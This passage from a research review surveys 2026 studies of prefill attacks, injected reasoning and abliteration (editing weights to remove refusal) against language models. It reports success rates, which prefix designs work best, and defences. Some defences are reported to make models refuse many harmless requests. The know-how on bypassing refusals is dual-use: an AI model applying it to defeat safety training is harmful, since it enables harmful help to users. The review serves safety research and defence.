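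Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss often doesn't matter, because many harmful requests need factual knowledge but little reasoning. That seems fair for their test set, which is mainly general requests for information. They did not test specialised technical requests, where a model might comply but get an essential step wrong.

### Whether the harmful answers are correct

The study relies on two automated judges. The researchers inspected some responses by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which they believe don't change the overall pattern. Neither judge can establish that harmful instructions would work, and the researchers did not check this because it would require sensitive expertise.

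They expect most of the harmful answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Their maths results weaken this argument for gpt-oss with an empty channel, because prefilling made the model much less accurate on harmless problems.

Researchers can test accuracy without dangerous material by training a model to refuse a harmless subject, jailbreaking it and checking its answers. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment of this kind in which jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. That is the largest drop among the attacks tested, and it may not apply to prefilling, but it shows that a fluent, detailed answer can be a poor guide to whether an attack has preserved the model's abilities.

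### Models released later in 2026

*J-Anchor* comes closest to a replication on newer models. Before testing its defence, it measured attacks on undefended models using a short fixed prefill and a longer one of 500 tokens. The table gives success rates on StrongREJECT.

| Model | No prefill | Fixed prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking off | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
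| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |

The two newer models refused every request without a prefill, yet the fixed prefill worked on them more often than on Llama-3.1. These rates come from one attempt per request, so repeated tries don't inflate them. A HarmBench classifier judged the responses. This is less demanding than also requiring a high usefulness score, and the percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Struppek and colleagues.

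The models are also small, and Qwen3.5 had its thinking turned off. The experiment therefore supports the finding that newer models remain vulnerable to answer prefixes, but it can't show how large reasoning models from the same year respond to a prefill inside the thinking block.

*J-Anchor* offers a partial explanation for the strength of longer prefills. It tracked internal signals associated with refusal and with recognising harm, and both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal remained above that level. Restoring the refusal signal during generation cut the success rate of the 500-token prefill to 0.3% or less on all three models in the table.

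On Gemma 4, pushing the internal states in random directions worked almost as well, with an attack success rate of 0.3%, so the low attack rate is weak evidence that refusal signals in particular were responsible. On Qwen3.5, random directions left the rate at 59.1%, so the direction clearly mattered.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* takes its requests from ClearHarm and pairs each with 23 prefixes. An abliterated Gemma model wrote the prefixes, which follow the FAR.AI strategies. The paper's judge gives a one-word verdict of refused or complied, so it would count an empty promise to help as a successful attack, while the FAR.AI study would not.

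### Prefilling compared with editing the weights

Someone with the weights can also edit them to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. The original method averages the difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, treats the result as the direction of refusal, and edits the weights so that their output has no component in that direction. According to Young, this takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, and automated tools can do it.

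Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated versions of three models on ClearHarm, with five attempts per request and no prefill. The prefill figures for gpt-oss-120b were measured with an empty analysis channel.

| Model | Abliterated, 5 attempts | Best prefill strategy, 5 attempts | Any strategy, 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
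| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% |

The paper describes the two methods as roughly equal, which is true if the attacker uses every prefill. With five attempts each, abliteration did better on all three models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

The researchers also compared answer quality. For each request, they picked the most helpful response from each method, favouring longer ones, and asked GPT-5.2 which was better. They repeated each comparison with the order reversed. GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled response in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b. It preferred the abliterated model's response in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Using the model-specific prefills on Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the preference for prefilling to 28.5%.

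These results are weak evidence of which answers would be more useful, because GPT-5.2 was asked to pick the more detailed answer, not the more accurate one. The abliterated versions also came from different outside developers, so the difference between gpt-oss and Qwen may be due to the quality of the edits.

Abliteration can change behavior other than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft study, tested Gemma and Qwen models on a betting task. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer justifications for their decisions, which could help them in a comparison that rewards detail.

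A model that complies with an unsafe request doesn't necessarily do the task well. Young cites a security test in which removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### How much resistance to prefills is worth

If a developer made a model completely resistant to prefilling, an attacker with the weights could switch to abliteration. The resistance would help only to the extent that abliteration takes more effort than prefilling. For a popular model, that difference may be small, since many abliterated models are available on Hugging Face and the attacker may only need to download one.

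This argument would fail only if editing the weights became much harder. Young tested whether it had by comparing older and newer models in five pairs from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Automated tools edited each model within the same search budget, and a judge measured how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited model still refused.

After edits that remove refusal directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models. After edits that optimise the weights more broadly, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Some newer models were harder to edit, but there was no uniform trend. Only OLMo's increase with the direction-based methods clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The search was also limited to 100 trials, and a determined attacker could run more.

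One defence against abliteration that Young cites plants decoy directions, which cut an automated attack's success on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. But in another cited test, several defences based on fine-tuning still allowed 79% to 98% success when the attacker tried 96 edits and kept the best. An attacker can also retrain the model, as Qi and colleagues did with 100 harmful examples.

*INSEP* (2026) tries to defend against both abliteration and prefilling. For prefilling, it trains the model to refuse after an affirmative opening, sampled at each training step from a pool of 86. The two test openings are different but also affirmative. One adds a colon and a line break, and the other turns the request into a title. In the FAR.AI study, simple agreement was much less effective than simulated system messages or invented citations, so a convincing test of such a defence would also need to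 include those.

Training a model to resist prefills is most useful where attackers can't edit the weights. Users of a hosted service that accepts prefills can write the start of the model's response but can't change its weights, so a model that recovers from a hostile opening blocks a real way to get harmful help. When people run the model on their own machines, the same training mainly deters those who would try a prefill but wouldn't look for a copy with edited weights or make one.

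## June to September 2026: When the model decides, and why injected reasoning can have no effect

Recovery training such as RECAP depends on a model being able to change course while it reasons, whereas attacks on the thinking block depend on the model continuing the reasoning already there. Two studies from 2026 found limits to both assumptions. In June, researchers at Princeton University reported that four open-weight reasoning models rarely switched between refusing and complying once they had started reasoning. In September, Brůna and colleagues reported that inserting harmful reasoning into three models had almost no effect unless the attacker also wrote the first words of the answer.

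### Predicting a refusal from the first thinking token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The prompts were 2,500 harmful ones from WildJailbreak and Fortress, plus several thousand harmless ones that sound suspicious. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers agreed.

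For every token it processes, a model computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this state at the first token of the thinking block, then trained a probe, which is a linear classifier, to predict from it whether the model would eventually refuse.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%.

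Those AUROC figures presumably come from testing harmful and harmless prompts separately, because the scores were higher when the two were pooled, from 0.90 to 0.97. Pooling makes the task easier because a probe can do fairly well just by recognising which requests are harmful.

A probe given only the text of the first reasoning word was almost useless for prediction, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60. The predictive information is in the model's internal state, which reflects the whole prompt. When the researchers moved the probe back through the prompt, the signal was weak for most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end. They call this stage "prefill", the usual engineering term for processing a prompt before generation starts, which is unrelated to a prefill attack.

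They also measured how far apart refusals and compliant answers were at each point t in the reasoning:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}.$$

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average internal states for traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. The separation was large at the start, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B and two models trained on R1's outputs.

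A good prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so plainly harmful that careful reasoning would lead to the same refusal. They therefore tested whether the reasoning changed the outcome.

### How much the rest of the reasoning changes

For each prompt, the researchers generated eight reasoning traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final answers from every partial trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is the average of

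$$4q(1-q).$$

This measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all or none are. A split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. The average was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further as the traces grew longer.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning mostly completes a course the model has already taken. The measure supports this only indirectly, because it shows that answers from the same partial trace agree with one another. In a related test of shorter reasoning, the software cut the trace and forced an immediate answer. If it did the same here, answers forced 20% of the way through the trace could agree with one another and still differ from those the model would give after finishing its reasoning. The first fifth of a long trace can also be long, so the result doesn't show that the first few words determine the answer.

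In a second test, the researchers looked at places where the reasoning seems to weigh both sides. Three outside models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before and just after each change and sampled 100 answers from each version.

Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of them were made when at least 95% of the answers were already on one side. Changes that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text implied. These results suggest that the models can change their answers while reasoning but seldom do.

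The third test compared thinking on with thinking off, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss refuse both more often. This fits the earlier experiments, in which empty thinking blocks made Qwen3 safer and gpt-oss less safe. Forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point made little further difference.

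The end of the reasoning may matter more than the middle. Ri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yin and colleagues, which found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal signal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

### Nine defences and their cost

Ri and colleagues also tested nine defences on the four models. Three act during generation. The SafePath primer is inserted by software, PSR pauses regularly to ask the model whether its text is harmful, and SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's next-token probabilities suddenly become more concentrated. The other six (STAR-1, SafeKey, R1-ACT, ThinkSafe, STAIR and RAPO) retrain the model. The comparison did not include RECAP or SARA.

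The table shows five of the nine on two models. Lower is better in every column.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B, harmful requests answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless requests refused | gpt-oss-20b, harmful requests answered | gpt-oss-20b, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| SafePath primer | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
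| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

None of the 36 combinations of model and defence improved both measures. Most made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Four of the six training methods made gpt-oss-20b answer a larger share of harmful requests. STAR-1 trains on reasoning written in another model's style, which may have weakened the safety reasoning that OpenAI had trained into gpt-oss.

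The defences that act during generation also made the models' reasoning change direction less often. On Olmo and Phi-4, changes that affected the answer fell by at least the same percentage as changes overall. The inserted safety text therefore seems to have worked by pushing the model towards refusal from the start, with no sign that it made the model weigh the request more carefully.

RECAP had done better than this in Peng and colleagues' tests, where it made the 8B distilled R1 model safer and slightly more helpful on XSTest. It might not do as well here, because these harmless prompts are much harder. The undefended gpt-oss-20b refused 7.9% of XSTest's harmless requests but 58.1% of those in OR-Bench, one of the sets Ri and colleagues used. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an 8B model with RECAP, it answered only 67% of OR-Bench.

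### Inserted reasoning with and without an answer prefix

If the early part of the reasoning largely determines the outcome, an attacker who writes that part should gain a lot. Brůna and colleagues tested this with their six combinations of answer prefix and inserted reasoning, using 100 AdvBench requests for each. They attacked one open-weight model, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two closed models for comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

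An uncensored chat model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, wrote a harmful step-by-step plan for each request. The researchers added a fixed closing sentence to each plan to discourage the target from reasoning further. They put the plan in DeepSeek's reasoning field and, for the two closed models, in a fabricated thinking block.

| Answer prefix | Inserted reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
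|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None | Yes | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Fixed phrase | No | 19% | 78% | 1% |
| Fixed phrase | Yes | 65% | 99% | 1% |
| Specific to the request | No | 56% | 83% | 1% |
| Specific to the request | Yes | 76% | 97% | 0% |

Inserted reasoning had no measurable effect by itself. Combined with the fixed phrase, the same reasoning more than tripled the success rate on DeepSeek.

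Splitting the probability of harmful help into two factors, as in the toy model of the first section, shows how both results can be true. Let z be the inserted reasoning and let "open" mean that the answer begins compliantly. Then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid z)=P(\text{open}\mid z)\times P(\text{harm}\mid \text{open},z).$$

An answer prefix sets the first factor to 1, so the rise from 19% to 65% means the inserted reasoning greatly increased the second factor. Without a prefix, DeepSeek had to produce the opening itself. The success rate was 0%, so the first factor stayed close to zero.

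With no successes in 100 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the second factor was around 65%, DeepSeek began compliantly at most about 5% of the time. That estimate is rough, because an opening the model chose itself might have led to harmful help more or less often than the fixed phrase did.

Partial compliance also fits this account. DeepSeek began to give harmful help and then broke off in 22% of cases with the fixed phrase alone, but in 3% when the reasoning was added. The inserted plan seems to have made the model less likely to abandon an answer it had begun.

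Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with at most 1% of requests in any condition, although in up to 8% it began to help and then stopped. The services around the closed models could explain part of the contrast between them. Google leaves its adjustable safety filters off by default for Gemini 3, while users can't turn off Claude's safety measures.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged all the responses, including its own. When judging, it may miss the same kinds of harm that it misses when answering, which makes the comparison between DeepSeek and Gemini less certain. This matters less for the null result, because it appeared in all three models and a plain refusal is easy to recognise. However, the judge's instructions mention only the request and the response, so it's unclear whether harmful text in any further reasoning by DeepSeek would have counted.

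### Finished thoughts and unfinished sentences

Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to where the inserted text stops. The plan they insert ends with a complete sentence or a closing think tag, after which many continuations are plausible, including the refusal that safety training has made likely. An answer prefix stops in the middle of a sentence, and almost every natural way to finish that sentence is compliant.

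This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure next-token probabilities. Their design also changes two things at once, because the answer prefix is unfinished and comes after the reasoning, in the answer itself. Either difference could explain the prefix's effect.

A better test would vary incompleteness and position separately. Researchers could cut off the injected reasoning mid-sentence in one condition and end the answer prefix with a complete sentence in another. If incompleteness matters more, the unfinished reasoning should become effective and the complete answer prefix should lose much of its effect. If position in the answer matters more, the complete answer prefix should still work.

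DeepSeek V4 Flash is open-weight, so researchers with enough hardware can also directly measure the probability of a refusal after each kind of insertion. Running the weights instead of using DeepSeek's interface would rule out another possibility, that the interface handles the reasoning field differently when the answer field is empty.

A third test could use the method of *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which blocked the early part of a response from attending to the prefill. The refusal rate rose by 21 percentage points, and blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere didn't have this effect. Using the same intervention on DeepSeek could show how much of the compliance depends on the unfinished words and how much on the reasoning before them.

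The same study found that a model under attack still represents the request as harmful, as strongly as when it refuses. This has to be true at the prompt's tokens, because later text can't change states the model has already computed. That constraint also limits what the Princeton probe can show about prefilling. A probe that reads the end of the prompt would give the same prediction whether or not an attacker then wrote a compliant opening, so an early refusal signal doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

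Earlier experiments give the explanation mixed support. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis made an answer prefix much more effective on Qwen3-8B by changing only the punctuation and spacing at its end, so the exact stopping point can matter a lot. But Chen and colleagues' forged reasoning worked on gpt-oss-20b most of the time even though it was complete. In *Self-ReSET*, complete traces of a model's own unsafe reasoning also worked about as well as shortened ones. Evidently, only some models remain able to refuse after a complete piece of unsafe reasoning.

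### Why other reasoning prefills worked

The null result seems to conflict with several experiments in which inserted reasoning was enough to have an effect. The table lists three of them alongside it. The studies used different judges and requests, so the rates show only whether there was an effect and roughly how large it was.

| Study and target | Inserted reasoning | Where it stops | Where harm counts | Harmful responses without and with it |
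|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brůna and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Plan by an uncensored chat model | After a complete sentence | New output | 0% and 0% |
| Peng and colleagues, 32B distilled R1 | Opening by a less safe R1 model | After 200 words | Final answer | 28% and 65% |
| Struppek and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Thinking | Best of 23 strategies, five attempts | Varies | Reasoning or answer | 9% (in 115 attempts) and 92% |
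| Chen and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Argument that the request is allowed | After a finished reasoning stage | Final answer | Almost none and 57% to 70% |

Differences in what the studies counted as harm explain part of the disagreement with Struppek and colleagues. Kimi and R1 often wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused. Brůna and colleagues' closing sentence was meant to prevent further reasoning, which left the model little opportunity to write harmful content there. But Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues scored only final answers and still found large effects, so scoring can't explain the whole disagreement.

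The choice of requests may also have made the test harder for the attacker. AdvBench is an old and widely used benchmark, and current models refuse most of its requests. In the Princeton experiments, Qwen3-8B answered 12% of AdvBench requests with no special attack, compared with 30% of StrongREJECT and 57% of HarmBench. Injected reasoning that fails on AdvBench might still work on requests that models are less inclined to refuse.

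Peng and colleagues cut their openings after a fixed number of words, so many of the openings probably stopped mid-sentence. The target then had to finish a line of reasoning that another model had begun, and Brůna and colleagues' explanation predicts an effect in that situation. The distilled R1 models were also less safe to begin with, although the less safe opening weakened the much safer Qwen3-4B too.

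The source of the injected text may matter most. Wizard-Vicuna, which is not a reasoning model, wrote numbered plans that probably look little like DeepSeek's own reasoning. Struppek and colleagues' prefills became far more effective on gpt-oss-120b once they imitated that model's safety analysis. In *Self-ReSET*, untrained models gave unsafe answers to most requests after their own earlier unsafe reasoning.

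Brůna and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that one kind of harmful plan, complete and written by an unrelated model, fails on these three models when used alone. It is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek V4 Flash would resist reasoning written in its own style or cut off mid-thought.

### Whether models notice text they didn't write

If imitation helps an attack, it may be because models recognise foreign text and discount it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. Harmful requests would have made the results harder to interpret, because a model might refuse to continue without noticing the inserted text.

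They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the reasoning, the start of the answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it. They counted a correct report as detection, and any final choice that went against the inserted argument as resistance.

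Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own unaltered text. Inserted reasoning was the easiest to detect, with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. That figure can sound more impressive than it is:

$$\frac{35.2\%+100\%}{2}=67.6\%.$$

Most of the overall score comes from the model's perfect score on unaltered text. It missed nearly two thirds of the insertions. A more detailed prompt raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%. Warning models about possible tampering before they answered also helped, but it increased false alarms.

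The three open-weight models in this test, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing. None of them is a reasoning model, so the result doesn't show how well R1 or gpt-oss would recognise a foreign passage in its thinking block.

Detection and resistance had different causes. When another model rephrased the inserted text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose by a factor of 4.7, but its resistance hardly changed. Text that argued against Opus 4.5's usual preference raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 32 but had a much smaller effect on detection. Opus 4.5 could therefore return to its own view without reporting any tampering. It could also report the tampering and follow the text anyway, which it did in 28% of cases when the inserted text was the opening of its answer.

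Brůna and colleagues suggest that prefill awareness may help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 resists their attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash detected insertions at above-chance rates, yet the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash complied with up to 99% of the harmful requests. Some ability to recognise inserted text evidently isn't enough to stop a model from continuing it.

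Apparent recognition can also come from superficial clues. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had left hidden tags in another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. When the researchers asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the foreign text unprompted.

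### Asking a model whether it meant its answer

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. They prefilled the models' answers, not their reasoning. After a model gave harmful help, they asked it in the next turn whether it had meant to say what it said or whether it was an accident.

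Among responses where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% as intended on average. A low claim rate means little if a model disowns everything, so the researchers also calculated a recognition gap:

$$\Delta=P(\text{claim}\mid\text{no prefill})-P(\text{claim}\mid\text{prefill}).$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 percentage points. It claimed about 87% of its ordinary responses and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The 3B and 4B models showed little or no ability to tell the two kinds of response apart.

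Much of this apparent recognition seems to be refusal. The researchers edited the weights of six models to remove the direction associated with refusal, as abliteration does, and the gap shrank to within 6 points of zero on all of them. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap on the four smaller models, so the refusal direction isn't the only influence. On Gemma-3-27B, removing the refusal direction clearly had more effect, leaving a gap of 2.4 points, compared with an average of 17.6 after removing a random direction.

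Another control used harmless prefills unrelated to the request. With these, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had gaps close to zero, so they had been reacting to the harmful content rather than the insertion itself. The two larger Gemma models did react to harmless insertions. When the researchers asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the response, the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill.

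Training improved the answers to the first question but, with three different training methods, widened the gap on every model from 8B to 32B. It also made most of the models more likely to comply with a prefill, by as much as 28.6 points on Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same weights to judge the inserted text and to continue it, so training one behaviour disturbs the other. They recommend screening outputs with a separate safety system.

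### What removing prefilling can and cannot achieve

A company that hosts a model can avoid the problem by refusing inserted text. Anthropic once recommended prefilling for tasks such as producing a fixed output format, though its older documentation didn't allow prefilling with extended thinking. According to Anthropic's API reference, some models no longer support prefilling, and requests to them that end with a partial assistant message return an error.

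Anthropic has also restricted changes to Claude's reasoning, which developers receive as encrypted blocks and send back on later turns. It now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the service drop the block. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that users can't turn thinking off on that model, which removes the official way to close the reasoning early.

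These restrictions cause problems for some legitimate developers. In its guidance, Anthropic asks them to check that the shared parts of consecutive requests are byte-for-byte identical, which can affect software that shortens or edits long conversations. In a post titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Claude 4.6 models in a coding tool failed after several turns with an error about unsupported prefilling. The user suspected that the tool had mistakenly placed an assistant message last.

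A restriction on prefilling also has to cover every route to the model. Google restricted prefilling for Gemini 3, but its OpenAI-compatible interface still accepted prefills. Brůna and colleagues reported the weakness to the affected companies in May 2026. They also distinguish the inserted text from the means of delivering it. A user who can't write the assistant's turn may still demand a particular opening through a system prompt or show the model examples of compliant replies. Chen and colleagues delivered their forged reasoning using only a user message.

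For open-weight models, such restrictions protect only the services that adopt them. A user can switch to a host that still accepts prefills, or download the weights and write any part of the output. Encryption doesn't stop someone who runs the model themselves, because they control the text that goes into it. Removing prefilling from closed models also prevents outside safety researchers from using it to study how a model continues harmful or misaligned behaviour that would be difficult to produce naturally.
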